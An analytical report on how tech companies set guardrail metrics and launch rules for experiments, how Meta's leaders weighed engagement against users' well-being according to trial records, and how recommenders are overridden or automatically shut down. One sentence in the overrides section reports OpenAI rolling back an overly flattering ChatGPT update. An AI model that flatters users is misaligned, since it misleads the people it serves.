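Spotify reports rolling back 42% of its experiments. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, attributes the rollbacks to regressions that guardrail metrics detect, but later describes the same 42% as changes that either failed to improve the target metric or damaged something else. Spotify's guardrail page also includes experiments with no improvement in the success metric. Neither source gives a breakdown, so the share that Spotify rolled back because of harm could be much smaller than 42%. Both also promote Confidence, the experimentation platform that Spotify sells.

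Wins are much rarer than rollbacks. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that in the two parts of the company that run around 80% of its experiments, about 12% of experiments produced a win. Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?* says the company runs more than 10,000 experiments a year. At a 42% rollback rate, that means at least 4,200 rollbacks, too many for a senior committee to consider in any depth.

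### Escalation to named people

Airbnb uses guardrails mainly to decide when people should look at a change. InfoQ's *Airbnb*, a trade report based on an article by the company's data scientist Tatiana Xifara, explains that the system is for changes that help one team's metrics and hurt another's. It has three guardrails:

| Guardrail | When it trips |
|---|---|
| Impact | The estimated loss is larger than a threshold, t |
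| Power | The standard error is too large, for example 0.8 × t or more |
| Significant negative effect | The metric falls by a statistically significant amount, however small |

If a change trips any of them, the affected teams and stakeholders analyse it further before it can launch. Airbnb also has a separate near-real-time system for catching major faults, which covers only the first 24 hours of a test (Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*).

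The power guardrail stops teams from passing the impact guardrail with a test too small to show anything, but the result can still easily be wrong. When the standard error is 0.8 × t, a harmless change has about an 11% chance of tripping the impact guardrail on any one metric, and a change that causes a loss of t has a 50% chance of not tripping it. Airbnb can also raise t for tests that cover a smaller share of users, so that they finish in about the same time as larger tests. The people in those smaller tests can therefore suffer a larger loss before anyone has to discuss it.

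The significant-negative guardrail is for especially sensitive metrics, and InfoQ's example is revenue. A company that applied it only to revenue would meet to discuss a tiny loss of revenue but not an equally small loss of satisfaction. Applying the guardrail to satisfaction too might not help much, because surveys rarely detect small losses.

Airbnb's system flags about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers eventually stop about five of them. These counts don't show whether the other 20 were false alarms or harms worth accepting, or whether the reviewers were too lenient.

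The Chinese video company Kuaishou uses a system of AI agents to propose, code and test changes to its recommender. *AgentX* (2026) reports that in three weeks the system turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes and raised the time users spend in the app by 0.561%. The system blocks changes that severely worsen a guardrail, refers moderate cases to people, and only monitors some metrics. A decline in one guardrail doesn't necessarily stop a change, because the agent also uses a composite score of several business objectives. A change that does moderate damage can still launch after an exception review if the gain is large enough.

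Most of Kuaishou's guardrails each cover only one part of the business, such as live streaming or advertising, while a small set of stability metrics applies to every part. A change to live streaming could therefore harm users elsewhere in the app without triggering an alert.

Meta researchers have proposed a more exact way to decide which cases need review. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, studied "neutral" launches, such as code migrations, which are meant to leave users' experience unchanged. They report that most experimentation platforms still pass such a change if its confidence interval includes zero. This rule is lenient when data is scarce and strict when data is plentiful, which is the wrong way round. They would calculate an expected loss instead:

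expected loss = probability of harm × average size of the harm if there is one

The company launches a change if its expected loss is below 0.3%, reviews it if the loss is between 0.3% and 1%, and blocks it if the loss is higher. Alcain and colleagues set these limits after examining 17 past tests, in which an expert committee had launched 14 changes and blocked three. The limits reproduced all 17 decisions. When the researchers left out each test in turn and reset the limits without it, the method still matched all 14 launches but only two of the three blocks. Three blocks are too few to show how well the method would catch bad launches, and nobody knows whether the committee's decisions were right.

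### One result under different rules

Suppose a new ranking clearly raises sessions, by 1.2%, while satisfaction falls by an estimated 0.6% (95% interval −1.4% to +0.2%). The table shows the decision under each rule, both for this test and for one with five times the data and the same two estimates.

| Rule for satisfaction | Calculation | Decision | Decision with five times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
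| Block only significant harm | The interval includes zero | Launch | Block |
| Non-inferiority margin of −1.0% | The interval extends to −1.4% | Block | Launch |
| Escalate losses beyond −0.5% | The estimate is −0.6% | Ask people | Ask people |
| Expected loss, with Meta's limits | 0.61% | Ask people | Ask people |
| Weighted score, satisfaction × 1 | 1.2 − 0.6 = +0.6 | Launch | Launch |
| Weighted score, satisfaction × 3 | 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6 | Block | Block |

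The first two rules reverse their decisions in the last column. With five times the data, the interval narrows to between −0.96% and −0.24%. The loss is now statistically significant, but the whole interval is within the margin. Whether the change "passed the guardrail" therefore depends on which guardrail the company uses and how long the test ran.

Spotify's full rule would block the change in both cases, in the first because it fails the margin and in the second because satisfaction is significantly worse. Under Airbnb's rule with t at 0.5%, the change would trip the impact guardrail and also the power guardrail, because its standard error of 0.41% exceeds the 0.40% limit.

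A team that wanted to launch could try collecting less data. With a quarter of the original sample and the same estimate, the interval would stretch from −2.2% to +1.0%, and the change would pass a rule against significant harm by a wider margin. The probability of harm would fall from 93% to 77%. Alcain and colleagues compare their method with a rule that blocks a change when this probability exceeds 80%, which would block the change with the full sample but not with the smaller one. But the expected loss would rise from 0.61% to 0.71%, because larger losses would now be plausible.

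The weighted score changes sign when satisfaction has a weight of 2. At a weight of 3 the score is negative but very uncertain, because satisfaction is the noisiest measure and the weight triples its error. Even if the sessions figure were exact, there would be about a 31% chance that the true score was positive. A company that wants satisfaction to count heavily therefore also needs to measure it more precisely.

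### The decision before the decision

These rules lead to different decisions from the same test results because somebody chose a weight, a margin or a threshold, probably long before the test began. Giving satisfaction a weight of 1 settles the case in the table and every later case in which sessions rise by more than satisfaction falls. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?* quotes Kohavi and colleagues' argument that a single metric "forces trade-offs to be made once for multiple experiments". Deciding once saves a lot of argument, but a company that chooses the trade-off badly will repeat the mistake hundreds of times.

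Margins can have a similar effect. Suppose a company uses only the −1.0% margin and launches ten changes, each of which lowers satisfaction by 0.5%. Each change could pass if its test were large enough, but together they would lower satisfaction by almost 5%, far more than the margin allows for a single launch.

When a launch rule favors engagement, the person who chose that rule may not have been in the launch review. At Spotify, some guardrails apply to every experiment and others to everyone who works on a particular part of the app, and teams can't remove either kind. The framework that Schultzberg and colleagues describe can still leave the choice of success metrics entirely to the experimenter. Alcain and colleagues propose that a central board set the tolerable loss and the blocking threshold. For changes that affect several metrics, the board would decide whether to judge the change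 by its worst result or by the sum of its losses, using agreed weights. The paper doesn't report that Meta has such a board.

### Fixed rules or discretion

One practical reason for fixed rules is that they make launch decisions more consistent. Schultzberg and colleagues say that the reasoning behind these decisions is seldom transparent and often varies substantially between teams in large organisations. Without a shared rule, one team might block a change to search because satisfaction fell, while another team ignores the same fall.

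Fixed rules also make it harder for people to interpret results in their own favour. Teams have usually spent weeks on a change and want it to launch. Rydberg advises them to define guardrails before the experiment, because people who wait for the results will explain away every regression. Following the rule also matters statistically, because the error rates that Spotify calculates are valid only if the company decides by the rule it planned for.

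A written rule can also be tested on past experiments. Chou and colleagues asked what Netflix would have gained if it had decided 123 past A/B tests under different rules. The existing rule was to launch the version with the largest significant gain on an old proxy. One alternative was to launch the version with the largest gain on a new proxy, if either proxy showed a significant effect.

Because a version often wins a test partly by luck, the researchers split each test's users into two parts. They chose the winner using one part and measured its effect in the other. They estimated that the alternative rule would have raised gains on Netflix's north star metric by 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and Netflix adopted the rule.

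The study is decent evidence that some rules are better than others, but not that rules are better than discretion, because it compared one fixed rule with another. It also measured success by the company's north star metric, so a rule that increased retention but left users less happy would have looked like an improvement.

The case for discretion is strongest when the company doesn't measure a harm, because a rule can't account for it. For example, a publisher might start writing angrier headlines after a launch. In its blog post *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, Spotify accepts that its rule won't suit decisions that depend partly on factors outside the experiment. Kohavi, Tang and Xu strongly favour a single criterion, but still say that a decision should ultimately draw on many sources, including surveys.

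A launch rule can only approve or reject the version tested, but people can also look for another version. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Bing that added extra links to advertisements. Revenue rose, but user metrics and page-loading time got worse. When Bing offset the extra space by showing fewer ads on each page, the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with no measurable harm to users.

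Even companies with detailed rules leave some room for judgment. When a guardrail gets worse and the main metric improves, Rydberg calls the choice "a judgment call" and says guardrails "don't automate the decision". The team should ask how large the loss is, whether it will last and whether the guardrail matters to users. These questions are sensible, but they also give a team that wants to launch many ways to argue for it.

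Escalation doesn't solve the problem of unlisted harms, because people review a change only after a listed metric has tripped a guardrail. A company that wants people to consider those harms too would need another way to send changes to review. For instance, it could let any employee refer a launch on the basis of complaints or research, and examine a random sample of the changes that passed.

It is also safer to let reviewers override the rule to stop a launch than to approve one. The team's incentives mostly favour launching, so if its members interpret results in their own favour, they are more likely to let a harmful change through than to block a good one. A reasonable policy would let reviewers stop a change that had passed the rule, but would require someone outside the team to give a written reason for launching one that had failed. This would delay or block some good changes, and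 the company could estimate how many by retesting a few of the changes it stopped. It could also keep a holdout for the flagged changes it launches anyway, about 20 a month in Airbnb's case, and check after six months whether users were worse off.

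## Who made the final decision in the documented cases?

Large companies settle most product changes through launch rules, without review by a senior executive. Disputes that do reach senior executives leave emails and memos, some of which journalists and courts have made public. Nearly all of the detailed records come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In several cases, they show who decided when engagement and users' outcomes seemed to conflict. In one important case, it is still unclear who refused a change or how far up the company the proposal went.

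### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority often belongs to whoever has the information. A leader can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but a leader who knows much less will usually approve it for fear of picking something worse.

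In their model, a leader and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike at first, and each can investigate at some cost. The leader learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed leader picks the project that is best for the leader, worth B. An uninformed leader accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which on average is worth only a fraction α of B. The leader's expected payoff is therefore

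E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of investigating

If E is 0.1 and e is 0.8, the leader makes an informed choice in 10% of cases and approves the subordinate's proposal in 72%. In the other 18%, neither knows enough, and nothing happens. If the two prefer the same project 70% of the time (α = 0.7), the leader approves a project they would not have chosen in about 22% of all cases. Overload and urgent deadlines make this more common by leaving the leader less time to investigate.

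Subordinates may also hold information back. A better-informed leader intervenes more often, which helps the subordinate only if the leader tends to choose what the subordinate wants. In the model, the subordinate shares information if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of their best result they can expect when the leader chooses and e is their chance of knowing the answer. Someone with an 80% chance of knowing the answer would share only if β were above 0.8.

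Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other person can check, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. Their model has one subordinate, but at Meta several teams with different aims tried to persuade the same leaders. A team that could report an exact change in comments or daily users had harder evidence than a team that reported experts' worries about teenagers. Applying the distinction to competing teams goes a little beyond the original model, but it helps explain several of Meta's decisions.

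Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, clearly has formal authority at Meta. Fortune reported in 2021 that he held a majority of the voting shares and controlled the board. Béjar, the former engineering director who worked on Instagram's survey of bad experiences, testified in 2026 that product designs changed only if Zuckerberg ordered it, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). But Béjar acknowledged that he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period at the company. No chief executive can follow thousands of tests, so Zuckerberg's real authority must have varied a good deal from one decision to another.

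### How far the records can be trusted

The documents became public mainly through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who gave thousands of pages to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, and through lawyers suing Meta, who have since obtained many more. Both selected material that supported a case against the company. Facebook objected in 2021 that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, complained similarly about small excerpts from long documents when he testified in August 2026, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

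The documented cases are good evidence of how particular decisions went but almost no evidence of how often leaders favour engagement, because the published cases may not be representative. Suppose a company has 100 disputes between engagement and well-being, and its leaders side with well-being in 80 of them. If lawyers publish ten of the other 20, the public will see only cases in which leaders chose engagement.

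Companies also influence which cases become public, partly by choosing which sacrifices of their metrics to announce. George Volichenko, a former Instagram data scientist, testified at the states' trial against Meta in August 2026. According to the legal news service MLex (2026), he said that Meta regularly marked sensitive messages as confidential legal communications, including more or less everything it wanted to keep private. The states made a similar accusation, but Meta's lawyers told the judge that the company had done nothing wrong.

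### Meaningful Social Interactions, 2018 to 2021

In January 2018 Zuckerberg gave Facebook's product managers a new goal. Until then their job had been to show users relevant posts, and now it was to get friends and relatives to interact more. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive use, such as watching videos, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

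Facebook had another motive, which it publicised much less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz that drew on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, that people were writing fewer original posts, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. In a training video, one employee connected the two motives by saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. At the start, Facebook's leaders therefore had little reason to think they were choosing between users and the business.

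Facebook measured the success of the change with a point system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Zuckerberg chose the goal, but whoever set the points and multipliers decided what "meaningful" meant in practice.

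The definition soon caused problems. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and no share included text, the post earned 545,000 points before multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes.

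BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti was not a neutral critic. But Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo that described "unhealthy side effects" on political content and news. Other researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 two researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own behaviour, so this estimate is weaker evidence than the analysis of reshares.

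Hagey and Horwitz report that many ordinary users told Facebook in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse, but in the holdout test described earlier, the new ranking slightly raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating. The holdout is better evidence about the average effect, because surveys repeated over time also reflect everything else that changed that year. The new ranking could have improved the average user's experience and still seriously damaged political discussion.

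Data scientists on the integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, looked for a fix. In April 2019, one of them proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. The team later concentrated on a term called downstream MSI, which raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing the term for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

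Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals, including one to remove the boost for other kinds of content as well. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he did not think they could "go broad". He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This is the clearest case in which the person with formal authority also had real authority. The integrity team shared its information with Zuckerberg, and he still rejected the broad version. The memo is Stepanov's summary rather than a transcript, so the exact condition may have been hers or Zuckerberg's. The article also gives no number for a "material" loss, which left much more room for discretion than a non-inferiority margin would have.

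The condition was also partly circular. The team wanted to remove the boost because MSI rewarded some comments and reshares that made the platform worse. Reducing these would lower MSI even if users were better off, so requiring no material loss in MSI could exclude the fixes that worked best. Zuckerberg could reasonably have replied that MSI also counted conversations between friends, which users valued, and that a large fall might mean fewer of those. Facebook could have checked by calculating how much of the loss came from deep reshares and how much from exchanges between people who knew each other.

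In August 2021, about 16 months after the memo, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed their benefits. The wider effort to reduce political content drew partly on user surveys and followed criticism of how protesters had used Facebook before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook had now accepted the integrity team's argument for politics as well as civic and health information, but still not for the whole feed.

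### The cosmetic filters

Some Instagram filters altered people's faces in photographs to imitate the effects of plastic surgery. In 2019, executives had to decide whether to keep Instagram's temporary ban on these filters. The decision concerned a feature rather than ranking, but it also involved weighing possible harm to users against growth.

Margaret Gould Stewart, then vice president of product design, wanted a permanent ban. According to Reuters' *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026), teams working on policy, communications and well-being preferred to keep the ban while they gathered more data on harm to teenage girls. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, warned that critics would "rightly" accuse the company of putting growth ahead of responsibility if it lifted the ban.

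Rolling Stone India's *Instagram Head Adam Mosseri Testifies, Says ‘Problematic Use’ Is Not ‘Clinical Addiction’* (2026) describes other executives' objections, using emails that lawyers displayed in court. John Hegeman thought the approach might be too focused on the United States and could make the company less competitive in Asia. Andrew Bosworth, now Meta's chief technology officer, found the research "compelling" but worried that a strict ban would push people towards less careful apps. He also suggested that Zuckerberg might want to review the proposal, partly because of doubts about the data on harm.

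Mosseri and Zuckerberg preferred to lift the ban and stop recommending the filters, an option described in emails as "a notable well-being risk" with a smaller effect on user growth. In the end the company restored most filters, left them out of its recommendations and continued to prohibit those that promoted plastic surgery. Gould Stewart wrote to Zuckerberg in April 2020 that she would support his decision but didn't think it was "the right call given the risks."

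Her email is good evidence that Zuckerberg made the final decision, because she called it his. It is less clear how well informed he was. The states' complaint, as summarised by the Washington State Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company had consulted 21 independent experts, that Instagram's head of public policy told him they were "nearly unanimous on the harm", and that he cancelled a meeting on the subject before vetoing the ban. AP's *New Mexico jurors watch Zuckerberg deposition in Meta child safety bellwether trial* reports that he said in the deposition that he had not found the "anecdotal examples" to be clear evidence of harm.

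The two sides disagreed partly about the burden of proof. Zuckerberg wanted clear evidence before banning something that people used to express themselves, while the well-being team wanted to keep an existing ban until the evidence was better. He had grounds for doubt, because agreement among experts does not measure the size of an effect. But a harm concentrated among vulnerable teenagers would be very difficult to detect in an ordinary survey, so demanding clear evidence first would in practice mean allowing the filters for a long time.

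Mosseri's testimony fits the model's account of overload. He said he had received many emails about the filters and might have misread one before he appeared to support restoring all of them. He also testified he had never worried about the effect on Meta's stock price. That could well be true, but the emails discussed user growth, which an executive can care about without thinking of the share price.

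### The default for "Take a Break"

Instagram introduced "Take a Break" in 2021. It prompted people to stop scrolling for ten minutes when a session had lasted longer than a set time. At first, it worked only for people who had turned it on. Volichenko joined Instagram's mental well-being team in April 2022, and one of his first tasks was to find out how many teenagers used the feature.

Fewer than 2% of teenagers were using the break reminder, by any of the three reported figures. Volichenko's team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had turned it on and then taken the break, and a later review found 0.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Meta Staffer Says 99% Of Teens Shunned Early Safety Tool*. NPR reports 1.8% from another internal document. That higher figure could also be right, since someone can turn on a reminder and ignore it.

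Mosseri had given a very different impression in his blog post at the launch, where he wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder in early tests kept it on. That percentage counts only the few people who had chosen the feature, so it could be high even if almost nobody used it. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never published the low adoption figure.

Volichenko's team wanted the reminder to be on by default. When that looked unrealistic for all teenagers, the team narrowed the proposal to children joining Instagram at 13, the minimum age. The company refused that too. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified, referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*).

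According to MLex, he explained the refusal to the jury by saying that people feared large declines in the core metrics, because several levels of leadership would then have to report the declines upwards and explain them. He did not cite a test that had measured the loss. A manager in that position has a strong reason to refuse even if the chief executive would have accepted the loss, because refusing avoids having to explain a decline.

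MLex attributes the refusal only to "Meta's leadership". Zuckerberg and Mosseri had formal authority over the default, but if the proposal never reached them, the managers below them who declined to pass it on had the real authority. The record doesn't establish that managers held the proposal back, but that explanation fits Volichenko's account better than a personal veto by Zuckerberg or Mosseri.

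Other people may also have limited what Mosseri knew. Lawyers for the states showed the court messages in which staff discussed a presentation on problematic content that teenagers saw on Instagram. The staff wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised limiting the data Mosseri would see, to reduce his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said that he had not known about the exchange and that it made sense for staff to check that information was accurate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates hold back information to protect their influence. If the messages mean what the states suggested, people can also hold back information because of legal risk, even when nobody wants more influence.

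Meta's lawyer Brian Stekloff responded that even a fraction of 1% came to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. Volichenko also conceded that the reminder would not suit everyone, because some teenagers with a problem open the app many times a day for short periods. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Mosseri said that most teenagers "didn't want it" and that Instagram launched it anyway. Meta turned the reminder on by default for teenagers in late 2024, about a year after the states sued.

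The later figures cast doubt on the argument about what teenagers wanted. Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on their accounts. Children under 16 need a parent's consent to remove them, so the figure doesn't show that 97% like the restrictions. Low use of a feature that people have to find and turn on also doesn't show that they dislike it. In both cases, the default probably explains usage more than teenagers' preferences do.

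The refusal's effect on teenagers is less certain. Béjar testified that the reminders were easy to ignore. If so, turning them on by default would probably have reduced time spent only slightly, and it would also have done little to help anyone. If managers were right to fear a large fall in use, the reminders must have been able to change behaviour. An A/B test on new 13-year-old users could have estimated the effect on usage in a few weeks.

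Volichenko, who left in early 2023, testified that his manager had told him not to worry about low adoption, because the team existed partly to protect the company against coming lawsuits. His account deserves less weight than the adoption figures, because he was recalling a private conversation and had left unhappy with the company.

### Goals for time spent

Zuckerberg conceded in the New Mexico deposition that time spent had once been one of the company's main engagement goals, including for teenagers. He said the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. When he testified in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer showed him a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram, in which average time on the app rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that milestones were not goals but results the company would expect if it did good work (Duffy,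 Delouya and Miracle, *Takeaways*).

A company can forecast a metric without trying to raise it. The difference between a forecast and a goal matters to users because a team trying to make Instagram more useful may build different things from a team trying to add six minutes of daily use.

A forecast works much like a goal, though, if managers have to explain why they missed it. Volichenko's account suggests that they had to do so, at least for the core metrics, five years after the change Zuckerberg described. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* that pay at Meta was linked to keeping young users online, again citing Béjar's testimony. Mosseri had also written that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on course to overtake TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg called time spent a proxy for how Instagram was doing against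 competitors. Meta may well have stopped giving most teams an explicit time target, but time spent still seems to have influenced what managers were willing to approve.

### The case for Meta's decisions

Meta denies the states' allegations, although it agreed to settle with them in August 2026, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports. Its best argument is that the evidence of harm was disputed and still is. The psychologist Jean Twenge, an expert witness for the states, told the Oakland jury that there was a clear causal path from social media use to poor well-being among teenagers. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that she had not published an academic paper that concluded this as definitively, and that her conclusions could not be attributed specifically to Facebook or Instagram. One of her own charts showed that boys who used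 no social media were unhappier than boys who used it for as much as five hours a day.

An executive who rejects a costly change on evidence like this may still be taking users' interests into account. Measures of what is good for users also conflicted in the X experiments and surveys described earlier. Zuckerberg also thought it "paternalistic" to deny people filters they wanted, and Bosworth's worry about other apps would apply even if the filters were harmful. If most users moved to a less careful competitor, a ban could reduce Instagram's growth without protecting many people.

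Meta also argues that its long-run interests match those of its users. Mosseri testified that profiting from decisions that harmed people's well-being was bad for the company in the long run, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg estimated that teenagers brought in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue, although critics reply that Meta wants them as future adult customers. Bansal (2026), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, quotes trial lawyer Kimberly Pallen, who thought Zuckerberg's account of adding safety features over time supported the claim that Meta had acted reasonably.

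An important weakness of the argument from weak evidence is that the same leaders influenced how much evidence existed. In autumn 2018, Facebook researchers proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications about likes. A planning document listed lost engagement as a possible downside. The company never carried out the audit, according to Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*. According to the states' complaint, the vice president of research told Zuckerberg in April 2019 that there was growing evidence of a slightly negative average effect on well-being and asked for investment, which the leadership team declined.

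Meta says it did other research on the subject and acted on it. In May 2019 its researchers published a survey of 20,000 users, which found that about 3% of American users both had problems such as lost sleep and felt they could not control their use. The researchers recommended making breaks easier, and "Take a Break" followed two years later. But the survey measured how many people had a problem. To decide what to change, a product team would need evidence of which features contributed to it, which the audit would have examined.

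The arguments also don't apply equally to every decision. Respect for expression and uncertainty about harm are fairly strong reasons not to ban a popular tool for adults. They are much weaker reasons to leave a break reminder off for 13-year-olds, who could have dismissed it or turned it off, because an inexpensive and reversible change needs less proof than a ban.

### When leaders accepted a loss

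Facebook's leaders sometimes accepted a fall in an important metric. Adopting MSI is the best-documented example, because Zuckerberg publicly predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, and internal memos reported that they did. Facebook also gave up a signal it had designed to increase interaction when it changed downstream MSI for civic and health content in 2020.

YouTube made similar choices when it moved from clicks to watch time and when it ranked tabloid-style videos lower, since each change reduced a measure of usage at first.

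In most of these cases the company gained something else that it wanted. MSI slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. YouTube's early losses were followed by gains in retention or watch time. These decisions are good evidence that leaders will give up a short-run metric for a long-run one, but weaker evidence that they will accept a permanent loss because users are better off. The 2024 default for "Take a Break" might be a case where leaders accepted such a loss, but Meta was also facing a lawsuit by then, which may have influenced the decision.

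Zuckerberg had told everyone before the MSI change to expect less time spent, so a manager whose figures fell in 2018 already had an explanation that the chief executive had approved. Volichenko's managers apparently had no such explanation available when the break reminder was refused in 2022. A company that wants its well-being teams to have some authority could approve a fall in advance, for example by stating in writing that a default for new 13-year-olds may reduce their time spent by up to 5%. Managers would then have to explain only a larger fall, and couldn't cite a smaller one as a reason to refuse the default.

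## How is an automated recommender overridden, and who is allowed to do it?

An override is a human decision to stop, reverse or alter a choice that a recommender made or its metric favored. The table lists overrides from the narrowest, which affect one post, to the broadest, which change every feed on the platform. Companies rarely publish a general rule about who may use each type, so the speeds and ranks in the table come mostly from individual cases.

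| Override | Speed | Main side effect | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or boost one item | Under a day for Elon Musk's posts in 2023 | A boosted post displaces others | TikTok staff; Twitter's owner |
| Demote a class of content | The same day at Facebook on 6 January 2021 | Harmless posts in the class lose reach too | Managers at emergency meetings |
| Change a weight | Minutes to make, weeks to test | Nearly every feed shifts a little | Ranking engineers |
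| Refuse a launch | Immediate, since users keep the old version | Users lose any benefit of the change | Launch reviewers; occasionally the chief executive |
| Roll back a release or test | Within a day under Airbnb's automatic system | Good changes in the same release go too | The team running the test, or software |
| Suspend a ranking feature | About a year for part of Facebook's reshare boost | Engagement or growth may fall | Senior executives |

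When an override is slow, the cause is usually the need for approval rather than the software. Facebook took about a year to partially cut its reshare boost because the integrity team had to run tests and persuade executives. Boosting a single post requires almost no one's agreement, so it is fast but also easy to abuse.

Rollbacks work best soon after a release. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update within days. After a year, engineers can still restore a recommender's old code, but publishers will have changed what they write, and the model will have trained on a year of user behaviour under the new ranking.

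### Automatic shutdown

Some companies let software stop a harmful test without waiting for a person, under a rule that people chose in advance. Lin and colleagues describe Airbnb's system, Safe Deploys, which shows a change to users in stages and recalculates the results in near real time. If any metric falls by more than 20%, with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less, the system shuts the experiment down immediately. After 24 hours, a slower and more complete analysis takes over.

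Before Safe Deploys, nearly a quarter of Airbnb's teams expanded their tests by hand. They raised the number of users, checked the performance graphs and repeated this until they reached their target. Teams often missed significant losses this way because the losses were too small to see on a graph. A comparison with a control group can reveal them.

Lin and colleagues expected coworkers to resist because the fast metrics were similar but not identical to the familiar ones, teams would give up control over expanding and stopping their own tests, and false alarms would force them to start again. They therefore presented the system as an addition to existing practice and let experimenters stop a test themselves at any time. They also kept improving the statistics. After a year as the default, Safe Deploys covered more than 85% of experiment starts and had helped prevent dozens of incidents.

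Lin and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the system raised. If the adjustment covers every metric and every repeated look at the data, the system should stop fewer than one in a hundred harmless tests. Requiring a 20% fall should make false alarms even rarer.

DoorDash, the delivery company, uses a similar system that disables a rollout when it damages an app-quality metric beyond a set limit. The people responsible for each metric set its limit, which seems sensible because the team that wants to launch can't loosen the limit on somebody else's metric.

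These systems act only on metrics they already have. Airbnb's fast pipeline reads events such as impressions and booking requests, so it wouldn't catch a change that people come to regret. Adding a survey wouldn't help much if the system reacts only to a 20% fall in a metric. If 80% of users normally have no bad experience in a week, that share would have to fall to 64% before the system reacted, by which point the share with a bad experience would have risen from 20% to 36%.

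Automatic shutdown can also block a change that helps users. Suppose a break reminder works so well that teenagers' time spent falls by a quarter. If time spent is a monitored metric, a rule like Airbnb's would end the test on its first day. A company that wants to run such tests needs someone with the authority to exempt a metric beforehand.

### Facebook's "break glass" measures

Facebook prepared its broadest documented overrides for the 2020 American election. It called them "break the glass" measures and refined them for months in case of a contested result, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. *Facebook Braces Itself for Trump to Cast Doubt on Election Results* reports that the company also mapped out almost 80 scenarios, many about what might go wrong before people voted. According to an internal document quoted in *Internal Alarm re Facebook*, there were about 15 measures before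 the election and another 15 in the days after it.

Several of Facebook's measures restricted groups. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* lists freezing comments on some group posts and preventing groups from adopting names that denied the election result. Facebook also wanted to limit recommendations of political groups, but its classifier struggled with groups less than two weeks old. Many of the "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that the election had been stolen, were that new. Tech Policy Press explains that Facebook therefore stopped recommending any group less than 21 days old. Because this rule did not rely on the classifier, it also applied to new groups unrelated to politics, such as gardening clubs.

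Accounts differ on how the measures ended. Frances Haugen said that Facebook turned them off or restored the old settings as soon as the election was over. An internal spreadsheet described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) shows that the company rolled back as many as 22 measures at some point after the vote. Facebook replied in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) that it had responded to specific signals, such as spikes in reported content. It said it turned some measures off gradually as those signals returned to normal and kept many in place until the inauguration.

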